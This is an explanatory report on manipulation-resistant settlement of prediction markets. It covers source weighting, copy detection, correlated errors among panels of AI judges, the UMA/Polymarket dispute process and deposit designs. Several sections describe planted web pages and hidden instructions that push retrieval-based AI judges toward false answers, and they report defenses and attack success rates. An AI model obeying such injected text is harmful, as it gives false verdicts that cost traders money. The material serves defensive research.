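Requiring all sources to agree makes a false verdict very expensive to buy, but it lets anyone who can corrupt the weakest source block a true one. If the platform refunds all stakes when the sources disagree, a trader about to lose $10,000 would come out ahead by paying $1,000 to cause a disagreement. If the platform treats disagreement as a No, anyone who blocks a true Yes gets a false No.

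### Weighting the sources

A platform can give weak sources less weight instead of excluding them. Müller and colleagues analyzed this approach for oracles that combine prices from several trading pools. In these pools, the cost of moving the price by a given factor is proportional to the pool's depth.

The oracle can combine the prices by taking a weighted median. It sorts the prices from lowest to highest, adds up their weights in that order, and reports the price at which the sum reaches half the total weight. To move that price, an attacker has to corrupt pools that hold at least half the weight. Müller and colleagues proved that weighting pools in proportion to their depth maximizes the minimum cost of an attack, however far the attacker wants to move the price.

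In the five-website example, weighting each source by the cost of corrupting it gives the $200,000 source about 78% of the vote. The cheapest successful attack then costs $200,000, which is 25 times as much as with equal votes. No other weighting can raise that cost further. If the most expensive source has at least half the weight, an attacker can succeed by corrupting it alone for $200,000. If it has less than half, the attacker can succeed by corrupting the other four for a total of $58,000.

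But the $200,000 source now determines the verdict whatever the other four show. The platform is again relying on one map or one thermometer, and an accidental error in that source settles the bet. Keeping every source below half the weight avoids this but caps the cost of an attack at $58,000.

Adding sources raises the cost of manipulation more when the sources are about equally hard to corrupt. If three sources with equal votes cost $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000 to corrupt, corrupting a majority costs at least $110,000, compared with $70,000 for the most expensive source alone.

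The theorem also relies on assumptions that hold for trading pools but usually not for web sources. A pool's depth is public, but the cost of corrupting a newspaper has to be guessed. If an employee of the "$200,000" source would change its page for $15,000, an attacker can buy the whole verdict for $15,000. The theorem also assumes that an attacker pays for each pool separately, but a single false press release can mislead several websites at no extra cost.

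### Averages and large lies

When the sources report numbers, a platform might take their mean instead of their median. Suppose five thermometers read 18°C and a bet pays out at 20°C. Changing one reading to 28°C raises the mean to 20°C but leaves the median at 18°C. Typing 28 into a web page is as easy as typing 19, so an attacker can move the mean to the payout threshold by corrupting only the cheapest source to corrupt.

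An attacker loses more money the further they push up the price in a trading pool, but Müller and colleagues show that once the price has tripled, each further increase adds less and less to the loss. The cheapest attack can therefore be to push one small pool to an extreme price. Suppose one pool holds $10,000 on its dollar side and another holds $990,000, and the oracle weights them by depth. To quadruple the weighted mean, an attacker can multiply the small pool's price by 301 and leave the large one alone, at a loss of about $154,000. Quadrupling the price in both pools would cost $500,000. If the oracle used a weighted median instead, the attacker would have to quadruple the price in the large pool, which would cost $495,000.

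For small distortions, the mean is somewhat safer than the median. It can cost up to about twice as much to manipulate, because the attacker's best approach is to move every pool slightly, whereas manipulating the median requires moving only pools with half the weight. If arbitrageurs instantly equalize prices across the pools, the mean and the median are equally safe.

When a platform averages several models' probabilities, an attacker can change the verdict by manipulating just one model. If four models put the chance of Yes at 40% and an attacker manipulates the fifth into answering 99%, the average is about 52%, enough for a Yes verdict if the threshold is 50%. A majority vote would still give No by four to one.

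### When several sources are really one

A news agency sells the same report to many newspapers, so five newspapers can print one reporter's mistake. Newspapers with the same owner may share a publishing system, and someone who breaks into it could alter stories in all of them. Weather websites republish readings from airports, so three websites that agree on the temperature in Paris may be repeating one thermometer's reading.

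This can make a majority much cheaper to buy. Suppose the three most expensive websites in the example all publish reports from the same freelance writer, who would falsify one for $3,000. The attacker gets three votes for $3,000, even though two of those sources seemed the best protected.

Computer scientists have studied this problem for years in databases that combine facts from many websites. *Data Fusion* (2015) defines copying broadly, to include any case where two sources take the same data, directly or through others, from a common origin. By this definition, two newspapers that print the same agency report are not independent, even if neither took it from the other.

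Agreement alone is poor evidence of copying, because accurate sources agree when both are right. Shared mistakes are better evidence, because two independent sources will seldom make the same one, as *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example in which ten sources list the capitals of five US states. Two sources that were each right only 20% of the time were about 49 times as likely to name the same wrong capital if one had copied the other as if they were independent. Given all their answers, the chance that they were independent was 0.004%. Another pair agreed on four capitals but had a 79% chance of being independent.

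This method is weaker for a yes-or-no question, because there is only one wrong answer and independent sources will often share it. The details around the answer are more useful. Two articles that misspell the same name or give the same wrong time probably have a common origin.

A platform could check its sources before it opens a market:

1. Find out where each source gets its information, from credit lines on news articles or station codes on weather pages.
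2. Look up who owns each source and who can edit it.
3. Compare the sources' past mistakes, including small ones.
4. Compare when they publish. If four websites always change a figure within minutes of a fifth, they are probably copying it.

Sources found to share an origin should get one vote between them. Some sources copy only part of the time. A local newspaper may send its own reporter to council meetings but rely on an agency for national news, so it could be independent for one bet and not for another. The 2009 paper proposes comparing a source's accuracy on the facts it shares with another source to its accuracy on the rest. A large difference suggests partial copying.

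*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes cases that are harder to detect, such as copying through an intermediary and errors that match for reasons other than copying. For example, two reporters may write their own articles after the same official misleads both. Websites that an attacker created last week have no past behavior to judge, so a platform should probably give them no vote. A newspaper that usually does its own reporting may still repeat a planted story when a verdict depends on it.

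### Three models reading the same pages

Kota tested a different kind of redundancy, using several AI models to settle prediction markets. The test used 1,189 Kalshi questions from markets that closed in May 2025 or later. For each question, a search engine collected up to ten pages published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model read the same pages, answered Yes or No, and rated their confidence from 0 to 1. The OpenAI model is GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its tables.

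Kota combined the answers by majority vote and by a vote that gave confident answers more weight. In a separate setup, each model saw the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer before the final vote.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% |
| Vote after debate | 76.11% |
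| Majority vote if errors were independent | about 91% |

The weighted vote got only 12 more questions right than DeepSeek did alone. Three independent models that were each right 82% of the time would together have reached about 91%, because two of them would seldom be wrong on the same question. But these models were often wrong on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with about 19% if their errors had been unrelated.

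The figures don't support very well Kota's explanation that accuracy was poor after debate because persuasive models talked others out of correct answers. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two answers can't explain a drop of seven percentage points. The models in this arrangement were already doing much worse before they saw one another's reasoning, perhaps because their instructions were different. The experiment gives no reason to add a debate, but it doesn't show that debate caused the drop.

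The models were more accurate when they agreed. When they split two to one, the majority was right 58% of the time. All three agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88% of those. They agreed with high average confidence on 563 questions, or 47% of the total, and were right on 97.87% of those. Kota proposes settling these automatically and sending the rest to people.

About 12 of the 563 verdicts were still wrong. The result may also slightly overstate accuracy, since Kota set the confidence cutoff using the same questions. Of all 978 unanimous answers, about 114 were wrong, whereas about seven would have been wrong if the errors had been independent.

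These models were small or dated, but a more lasting problem is that all three read the same evidence. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten pages mentioned him, so all three models answered No.

Kota did not test planted evidence and leaves it as a question for future work. A false page would have reached all three models. Kota suggests a page that fooled only two would split the vote and send the question to a person. But a page that fooled all three could produce a unanimous, confident verdict, which Kota's rule would pay out without a human check.

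Letting each model do its own search should make the models' errors less alike, but a majority vote could still raise the error rate if most of the models accept a falsehood. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, three of ten AI search systems cited planted articles about a debated question, and eight cited those about an invented concept. If every system that cited an article also accepted its claims, a majority vote among three of the ten systems, picked at random, would be wrong 18% of the time on the debated question, compared with 30% for a single system. On the invented concept, the vote would be wrong 93% of the time, compared with 80% for a single system.

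### Larger panels of models

Adding more models doesn't seem to solve the problem of shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula. If k models have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

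k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With nine models and an r of 0.391, the result is 2.18. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so even a panel of a thousand such models would be worth only about 2.6 votes. Kota's three models, with an average correlation of 0.6, were worth about 1.4.

Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent models. The right answer in these tests was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd.

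*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used a multiple-choice test with clearer right answers. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model got the answer right on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a comparison of 67 models, points out that if all the models get the same 10% of questions wrong, neither voting nor any other method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 90% of the time. In Kota's test, every model was wrong on 114 questions, or 9.6% of the total, so even a perfect method of picking the right model each time would have reached only 90.4%. The comparison also found that correlations between pairs of models can understate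 this problem severalfold. On some multiple-choice tests, though, almost every question was answered correctly by at least one model.

Better models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of accurate models were especially likely to give the same wrong answer. Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A platform can check for this overlap by comparing the models' mistakes, just as it can compare websites' mistakes to detect copying.

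Models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

These studies measured mistakes made without an attacker. A panel could do better against an attacker who had tailored a page to one model's habits, but no result here shows how much better. For now, a platform would probably gain more from using the best available model and improving its evidence than from adding weaker models to outvote it. A second model is still useful for detecting manipulation, because an attacker has to fool both models to avoid a visible disagreement.

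### Reading each page separately

An AI system normally reads all its retrieved pages together, so one planted page can affect how it interprets the others, for example through a hidden instruction to ignore them. Several research teams have tried to limit the damage by having the model answer from each page separately and then combining the answers.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version, RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents. For multiple-choice questions, the model answers once from each page and the majority wins. If nine honest pages produce six votes for Yes and three for No, one bad page can't change the result, whatever it contains.

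That allows a guarantee without guessing what an attacker might write. With ten pages, one of them bad, between 69% and 71% of multiple-choice answers were certain to stay correct. Without an attack, the method got 78% to 81% right. For questions with short written answers, the guarantee covered only 26% to 38%, because the system first has to combine differently worded answers. It either keeps words that appear in enough of them or combines the model's predictions one word at a time.

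In simulated attacks, the method did better than its guarantee. Attacks that had succeeded up to 97% of the time against an undefended system on short questions succeeded at most 15% of the time with the method in place. Ordinary accuracy usually fell only slightly, by seven percentage points at worst on the question-answering tests, and answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The guarantee weakens as the number of bad pages rises and disappears when five of the ten are bad.

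Reading pages separately also fails when no single page contains the answer, such as when a bet depends on the total rainfall in three cities and each page covers one city. Xiang and colleagues found that reading pages in groups of three removed the seven-point loss, but the guarantee is weaker because one bad page can then corrupt a whole group.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) lost less accuracy by using the separate answers only to choose which pages to trust. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of pages that ranked higher in the search results. The main model reads those pages together and gives the final answer.

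The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on questions about recent news. In the attacks, one of ten pages contained instructions to give a false answer.

| Method | No attack | Top-ranked page bad | Lowest-ranked page bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG's guarantee covers up to one bad page in five, provided that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes and there are enough pages. With a perfect checker, it covers any number of bad pages below half. The method favors high-ranking pages on the assumption that attackers find it hard to reach the top of the search results. This is reasonable for a question about a famous company, but in a data void the planted page may well come first. Xiang and colleagues put no trust in rankings for this reason.

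Two methods from 2026 compare numerical representations of the text instead of written answers. One of them, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), combines the retrieved texts into many small groups, looks for a cluster containing more than half the groups, and uses the group at its center. With 20% of the texts false, it was right 71% of the time on one set of questions and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time.

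Its guarantee holds only if more than half the groups are free of false texts. Eight texts form 56 groups of three. One false text leaves 35 clean groups, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers only one false text among the eight. It also doesn't cover hidden instructions.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measure how each page changes a separate model's internal state when that model reads the question, and discard pages whose effect differs from that of the majority. They proved that this removes every bad page if fewer than half are bad and the bad ones affect the model differently enough from the honest ones. Their tests included attackers who knew the method but had no access to the separate model. Hall's proposal to publish the whole settlement procedure before betting opens would give attackers that access.

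All of these methods need honest pages to outnumber bad ones. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both ignore answers of "I don't know," so if seven of ten pages are irrelevant, two planted pages can outvote the one honest page that remains. Quan and colleagues point out that an attacker can write several false pages that support one another. The $14 purchase by Liu and colleagues showed that such posts are cheap to buy, although getting enough of them into the search results would be harder. A platform should therefore group pages by owner and origin before counting them, so that one person's five posts don't get five votes.

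### What an attacker would still be able to do

Checking several sources can stop an attack that relies on corrupting one, if honest sources are plentiful. A single planted page about a national election should fail if the system reads each page separately and the others report the true result. The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport could not have decided a bet on the median of five nearby stations, since no other station in the area recorded the April 15 spike. But that contract would have to cover the temperature in the Paris area rather than at the airport, which might suit some traders less.

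If an attacker can corrupt several independent sources, requiring more of them raises the cost of an attack but doesn't make that cost grow with the bet. If the Myrnohrad bet had required two of three mapmakers to agree, someone would have needed a second false edit, which might have doubled the cost. If each source costs $2,000 to corrupt, a majority of five costs $6,000 whether the prize is $5,000 or $5 million. Protecting a $1 million prize would take about 1,000 such sources, and few events have that many independent ones. Honest mapmakers also disagree quite often, so a stricter rule would leave more bets unsettled.

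Adding websites or models gives no protection against a false report at the origin. If every newspaper relies on one agency reporter, an attacker can corrupt all their reports by threatening that reporter. Likewise, if the contract names a single source and that source publishes a false number, ten models will all read the same false number. A dishonest market creator can mislead all the models by wording the question misleadingly, or can ignore their answers and select the wrong outcome. On an obscure question with one honest page and three planted ones, a majority vote favors the planted answer.

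## Adding delays, appeals and deposits

Extra sources can't expose a false report when they all depend on it, but a platform can delay payment after its model answers, let people appeal to someone else, and require a deposit from anyone who vouches for an answer. Polymarket does all three. Its answers come from people rather than an AI system, but the same safeguards could follow an AI verdict.

A waiting period gives others time to correct a source. The false edit to the map of Myrnohrad was gone by the next morning, so checking the map again a day later would have exposed it. But waiting helps only if the rules let a correction change the verdict. In Paris, weather enthusiasts flagged the first suspicious temperature the same evening, but bets still settled on the sensor's readings.

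An appeal gives the attacker a second body to corrupt. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $2,000 to mislead the AI and $50,000 to bribe the panel that hears appeals. If somebody always appeals against a false verdict, misleading the AI is no longer enough. Because the panel has the last word, the attacker can let the AI answer correctly, appeal against the true verdict and bribe only the panel, for $50,000 in total. If the panel cost only $1,000 to bribe, the system would be cheaper to corrupt than the AI alone. And if the attacker misleads the AI with a planted page that the panel also reads and believes, they get past both for $2,000.

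A deposit puts a liar's money at risk, and a platform can require a larger deposit for a larger bet. But the deposit deters lying only if someone can recognize the lie and has the power to take the money, a penalty known as slashing.

### From proposal to token vote

Polymarket's documentation describes how most of its markets settle through UMA:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
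2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A dispute starts a new round with a new proposal. If nobody disputes that one, it stands.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal as well, the question goes to a vote. For 24 to 48 hours beforehand, people post evidence and arguments in UMA's chat channels.
5. Holders of UMA's token vote, which takes about 48 hours.

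An undisputed market settles about two hours after the proposal, and one that goes to a vote takes four to six days.

The winner of a dispute gets their own bond back plus half of the loser's, according to Polymarket's *Resolution*, an earlier 2026 version of the same page. A disputer therefore risks $750 to gain $375, which is worthwhile only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. Traders who hold the shares that should win have a stronger reason to dispute, but a bystander who spots an error has little reason to.

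The usual bond is also small compared with the larger prizes. Let u be the chance that a false proposal goes undisputed for two hours. On a prize of V dollars, and ignoring the cost of the shares, the attacker's average profit is

uV − (1 − u) × $750

For a prize of $20,000, a false proposal is worth trying if u is above 3.6%. For $1 million, u only has to exceed 0.075%, or about one chance in 1,300. If u were 1%, the bond on a $1 million prize would have to be about $10,100 to remove the profit. Large markets have more people watching them, so u probably falls as the prize rises. But it may not fall fast enough to remove the profit on an obscure question that one wealthy trader has bet on heavily.

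### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Its trading volume was about $7 million. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main example of a settlement failure. (This is a different team from the one that bought promotional posts for $14.) No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed settling the market as Yes. Others challenged the proposal, and UMA's voters still chose Yes. The two governments signed a deal on April 30, a month after the market's deadline.

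Reports at the time blamed one large holder, who had cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, from three accounts. Polymarket called the situation unprecedented but gave no refunds, saying the market itself had not malfunctioned.

UMA's threshold is 65%, so a quarter of the votes can't decide a question alone. Other voters must have supplied at least 40 percentage points. Some may have misread the news or the rules. Others may have followed the large holder, because UMA takes a small part of the stake of voters who end up on the losing side. Voters who expect a large holder to win are therefore safer voting the same way, even when they think the answer is wrong.

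It isn't clear how much the holder had bet on Yes, if anything. The case is strong evidence that a token vote can produce a false result, but weaker evidence that someone attacked the vote for profit.

The false vote also cost the majority very little. Voting doesn't use up tokens, and UMA's rules treat the winning answer as correct, so nobody could declare the majority wrong and slash its stake. The voters could lose money only if the scandal lowered the price of their tokens. A lower price hurts holders who voted honestly just as much, and the size of the drop has no fixed relation to what someone could win on a particular bet.

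### Approved proposers and the 2026 contracts

In August 2025, UMA's token holders voted to let only approved addresses propose outcomes on Polymarket. The Block reported that the initial list had 37 addresses, including those of employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA. *Why the Changes Were Made*, part of the independent PolymarketGuide, names the mineral deal among the controversies that led to the change. It also describes how inexperienced people kept proposing outcomes too early, losing their bonds and delaying payouts.

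The limit addresses the second problem better than the first. In 54% of the 3,323 UMA votes that Liu and colleagues collected from before June 2026, voters found that someone had proposed an answer too early. Experienced proposers should make that mistake less often. But anyone can still dispute, so a holder with enough votes could dispute two correct proposals in a row, risking $1,500 in bonds, and then win the vote with a false answer.

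Polymarket has since rebuilt its contracts, but in late 2026 it still uses UMA for ordinary prediction markets. Bets on whether a price will go up or down use Chainlink's average prices, with no proposals or votes. A new contract called OracleAggregator receives results from reporter modules and passes the final result to the market. The module for UMA's oracle belongs to UMA, according to OpenZeppelin. The design could presumably accept other oracles later, including an AI.

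According to Polymarket's documents, anyone can propose, but according to UMA's, requests include a list of approved proposers. UMA's account is probably right, since it is more specific and fits the 2025 change.

UMA's documentation also describes a newer safeguard, an automated system run by Risk Labs that reviews proposals and flags some of them. A flagged proposal gets a longer challenge period, which lasts until Risk Labs' review team ends it. Polymarket's developer notes now include a marker for this extended review. This is a sensible use of delay, since undisputed and unflagged markets still settle in two hours. But traders have to trust one company to flag the right proposals, and a false answer that looks ordinary may never get the extra time. If the platform used several AI models, disagreement among them could trigger the same longer review.

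These changes affect who can start the process and how long it lasts. The token vote still has the last word.

### Disputes over wording

Some of the biggest disputes have little to do with false information. In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. As Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reported, the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, and traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement could count. (The $345 million is probably trading volume.)

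The decision fell to UMA's token holders, nine of whom controlled half the voting power, according to Dina. An answer needed 65% of the vote, so those nine could together block any answer, but they couldn't impose one by themselves if everyone voted. According to Polymarket's developer notes, a disputed vote can roll into a later round.

A second dispute has reached court. Polymarket had asked whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. After the deadline, the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports Polymarket's position that confirmation outside the time frame doesn't qualify. On June 3, UMA's voters settled on No.

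Two traders sued Polymarket in New York on July 3, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They allege that Polymarket added wording that changed the question from whether a sale happened to whether it was publicly confirmed. They want the $1 a share that a Yes verdict would have paid, plus other damages. Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) covers a July lawsuit, apparently the same one, which alleges that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

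A useful test is whether honest people who knew all the facts would still disagree. In the mineral deal market, they would have had little to argue about, since there was no deal. In the Strategy market, both sides accept that the company sold bitcoin in May but disagree about the rule. Better evidence and bigger deposits can't settle a dispute like that. Slashing could do harm by punishing people for a reasonable reading of a badly written question. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets from their guarantees for this reason.

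Loose wording does help attackers, because a voter with money on one reading can vote for it and plausibly call it an honest opinion, with almost no risk of punishment. An advantage of an AI judge is that the platform can fix the model and prompt in advance, ask the model before trading opens whether, for example, an interim agreement would count, and rewrite the question if the answer is unclear or surprising.

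### A bribe the attacker may never have to pay

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a more theoretical weakness of such votes in a 2015 blog post, *The P + epsilon Attack*. If an oracle pays each voter a reward, P, for voting with the majority and nothing for voting against it, voters who expect the others to tell the truth have a financial reason to do the same.

An attacker now makes a public promise: anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up on the losing side will receive P plus a little more, which mathematicians write as ε (epsilon). With a P of $10 and an ε of $1, each voter faces these payments:

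| Vote | If the true answer wins | If the false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | $10 | $0 |
| False answer, no bribe on offer | $0 | $10 |
| False answer, with the bribe on offer | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe, voting for the false answer pays more whichever side wins. If all the voters act in their own interest, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing, because the bribe was promised only to those who voted for it and lost. The attacker still needs enough money to make the promise believable. With 100 equal voters, at most 49 could vote for the false answer and lose, so $539 would cover every bribe. A smart contract can hold that money and pay it automatically, so voters don't have to trust the attacker.

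Keeping votes secret until voting ends, as UMA does, doesn't prevent this. The contract can pay after the votes become public.

Real voters have more to consider than the table shows. Someone who owns many tokens would lose money if a scandal reduced the tokens' price, and may be able to swing the result alone. The bribe works best on a crowd of small voters who each assume that one vote won't matter. By Dina's figures, UMA's voting power is far more concentrated than that, but this also means an attacker could approach only the largest holders. Voters could also coordinate to defeat the false answer and leave the attacker having to pay the bribes. There appears to be no public case of anyone using this bribe against UMA.

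A language model has no use for the $11, but the people who hear an appeal against its verdict might. The weakness comes from judging voters only by whether they agreed with the majority. Removing it requires someone outside the vote who can find the majority wrong.

### How large the deposits have to be

Liu and colleagues propose a system built around that outside judge. Voters commit part of their stake to each disputed market. The market pays out after the vote, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a while. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds the vote wrong, the original payout stands, but the voters who backed the wrong answer lose their locked stake, which goes toward compensating the traders they harmed.

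For this to deter an attack, the total stake W behind a vote has to satisfy

W ≥ π/α

- π is the most that anyone could gain from a false verdict.
- α is the share of the votes needed to force one through.

An attacker has to control at least αW of the stake, and loses all of it if the reviewer does the job properly. If a false verdict could bring in $1 million and half the votes are enough to win, the total stake has to be at least $2 million, so that the attacker must risk at least $1 million to gain $1 million.

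This is close to Williams and Peterson's condition for token votes. If tokens became worthless after a false vote, their formula would also require a pool worth twice the possible gain. But slashing takes a definite amount from the people who voted falsely, whereas nobody knows in advance how far a scandal would lower a token's price.

A higher threshold reduces the required deposit. At UMA's 65%, the $1 million gain requires a deposit of about $1.54 million instead of $2 million. But a higher threshold also makes a true answer easier to block, and the formula doesn't protect against that.

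The rule also has to account for deposits that back several markets. Suppose $2 million of stake backs two disputed markets, each with a possible gain of $1 million and a 50% threshold. Each market passes the test on its own, but an attacker with half the stake could falsify both and gain $2 million while losing only their $1 million stake. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each market's required deposit among its voters in proportion to their share of the stake, and check that no voter's total exceeds what they have. A voter with $1 million could be the only backer of one market that requires a $600,000 deposit, but not of two. The required deposits for all the markets in a batch can't add up to more than the voters' total stake.

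All of this depends on π. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the market's open interest, which leaves out side bets.

### Paying voters to check

Deposits protect a market only if enough voters take part, and checking an answer takes time. Liu and colleagues would pay a fixed reward, R, for each disputed market, divided among the voters in proportion to their stake. A voter takes part if their share of R covers the cost of checking. If checking costs $4, a voter with 10% of the committed stake needs R to be at least $40, while one with 0.1% needs it to be at least $4,000. A few large voters are therefore much cheaper to attract than many small ones.

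The researchers estimated how large the rewards would need to be using 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026. They took each market's open interest at the time of the challenge as the possible gain, used UMA's 65% threshold, and gave voters the same stakes as UMA's actual voters. They ran 1,000 simulations per market for each of three assumptions about the average cost of checking.

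| Average cost of checking | What it represents | Reward sufficient for 99% of the markets |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | Checking with an AI's help | about $20 |
| $1 | About five minutes of a person's time | about $120 |
| $4 | About 20 minutes of a person's time | about $480 |

Even the highest figure is less than one $750 bond, so the bond that the loser of a dispute forfeits could pay for the voting.

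The figures exclude 24 markets, less than 1% of the total, because the required deposit was larger than all the stake UMA's voters had. These markets most need protection, and an attacker would look at them first. A false verdict in one of them could have been worth more than the stake needed to control UMA's vote, and UMA has no procedure for taking that stake from a winning majority.

The simulation also ignores the cost of tying up the stake, which it assumes stays locked for 48 hours after settlement. At a return of 10% a year, locking up a $2 million deposit for two days costs about $1,100, more than twice the highest reward in the table. Holders who would have kept their tokens staked anyway lose less. But this cost grows in proportion to the prize, while the cost of checking doesn't, so on a large market tying up the voters' money could easily cost more than checking.

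Low rewards may also leave one or a few large voters to decide a market. These voters would have enough at stake to make dishonesty unprofitable, but an attacker who hacked or threatened one of them wouldn't care about their losses.

### Honest voters and a trusted reviewer

Deposits discourage voters from lying, but they don't stop voters from being deceived. Liu and colleagues assume that a voter who pays to check learns the right answer. If voters check with an AI for 20 cents each, a planted page that fools the AI could fool most of them at once. The attacker would collect on the false verdict without risking a deposit, while the honest voters would lose theirs if the reviewer later discovered the truth. After a few such losses, careful people might stop voting on obscure questions.

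The guarantee also assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated result in time and that the reviewer always decides correctly. If the reviewer would take $100,000 to approve a false vote, the attacker keeps the $1 million deposit, and the cost of corruption falls to the bribe plus the cost of holding the tokens for a few days. A dishonest reviewer could also slash honest voters' deposits.

A reviewer that traders trust this much could settle the markets directly, as Kalshi's staff do. The main reason to limit it to appeals is cost. Most disputes concern early proposals, which ordinary voters can handle, so the reviewer would study only the few results that someone appeals. The small workload also makes it more affordable to use several people with public names and reputations to protect. But traders would still be relying on an institution, which a blockchain oracle is supposed to make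 less necessary.

The payout stands even after a successful appeal, so victims depend on the slashed stake for compensation. If that stake is in the oracle's own token, the token's price may have dropped by the time they receive it.

### Paying traders for evidence

If the main danger is that voters or models see only false evidence, it makes sense to pay people to supply true evidence. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market that pays traders for evidence as well as for good predictions. Traders can bet, submit evidence, or do both, and the payment for evidence is higher when the market is more uncertain.

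The proposal covers bets that an official result will settle, where the evidence only informs the price. It also covers questions that no outside source will ever answer, such as which language model is better at a certain task. There, the evidence consists of test questions with answers, and it decides the result:

1. The market stays open until traders have submitted a set number of pieces of evidence, K.
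2. For each possible outcome i, the market calculates θᵢ, the fraction of the evidence that supports it.
3. It then picks the winner at random, with each outcome's chance proportional to exp(θᵢ/τ). The setting τ determines how strongly the evidence affects the odds.

For example, let K be 100 and τ be 0.1. If 60 questions favor model A and 40 favor model B, A has an 88% chance of winning. With 61 and 39, its chance is 90%. One question makes little difference, and the team uses this to prove that a trader can't gain much by holding back evidence that hurts their bet.

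A trader who brings a lot of evidence is more of a problem. If the first 80 questions split evenly and one trader adds 20 that all favor A, A's chance rises from 50% to 88%. The proof assumes that traders already have their evidence and only choose how much to submit, so it doesn't cover people who fabricate evidence.

By default, a language model checks each piece of evidence for fabrication. Someone who thinks the model got it wrong can stake money on a dispute, and an adjudicator with access to the full history then decides. The stake discourages people from disputing everything that hurts their position, and the possibility of a dispute means that fooling the model may not be enough. But the adjudicator is another reviewer who has to be trusted. Checking for fabrication also doesn't catch selective evidence, such as an accurate test question that somebody chose because model A does well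 on it.

The payment may be the most promising part for AI verdicts. It would give someone who attended an obscure council meeting a reason to publish what happened, which could put honest pages where there would otherwise be only a planted one. But the payment is smallest when traders are nearly certain of the outcome, which is also when an attacker can buy the losing shares most cheaply. A platform might need to keep some reward available until the verdict is final, however certain traders seem.

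### The price in delay, capital and trust

The table compares the safeguards for a market with $1 million locked in it, assuming the money could otherwise earn 10% a year. The deposit in the last row is based on a possible gain of $1 million and a 50% threshold.

| Safeguard | Money tied up | Cost of tying it up | Whom traders have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour challenge period | $1 million | about $23 | Somebody to notice and dispute |
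| UMA vote | $1 million for four to six days | about $1,100 to $1,600 | The largest token holders |
| Extended review by Risk Labs | $1 million, with no fixed limit | about $270 a day | Risk Labs |
| Voters' deposits with a second review | $2 million for 48 hours after the vote | about $1,100, on top of the cost of the vote | The reviewer |

The short challenge period is worth having because it costs almost nothing and catches ordinary mistakes. But a two-hour wait would have been of little use in the Myrnohrad case, because the map's publisher didn't confirm the false edit until the day after it disappeared. Waiting a day or two would give source owners much more time to respond, and would cost only about $270 a day, or 0.03% of the money in the market. That seems a small price for most bets on elections or wars.

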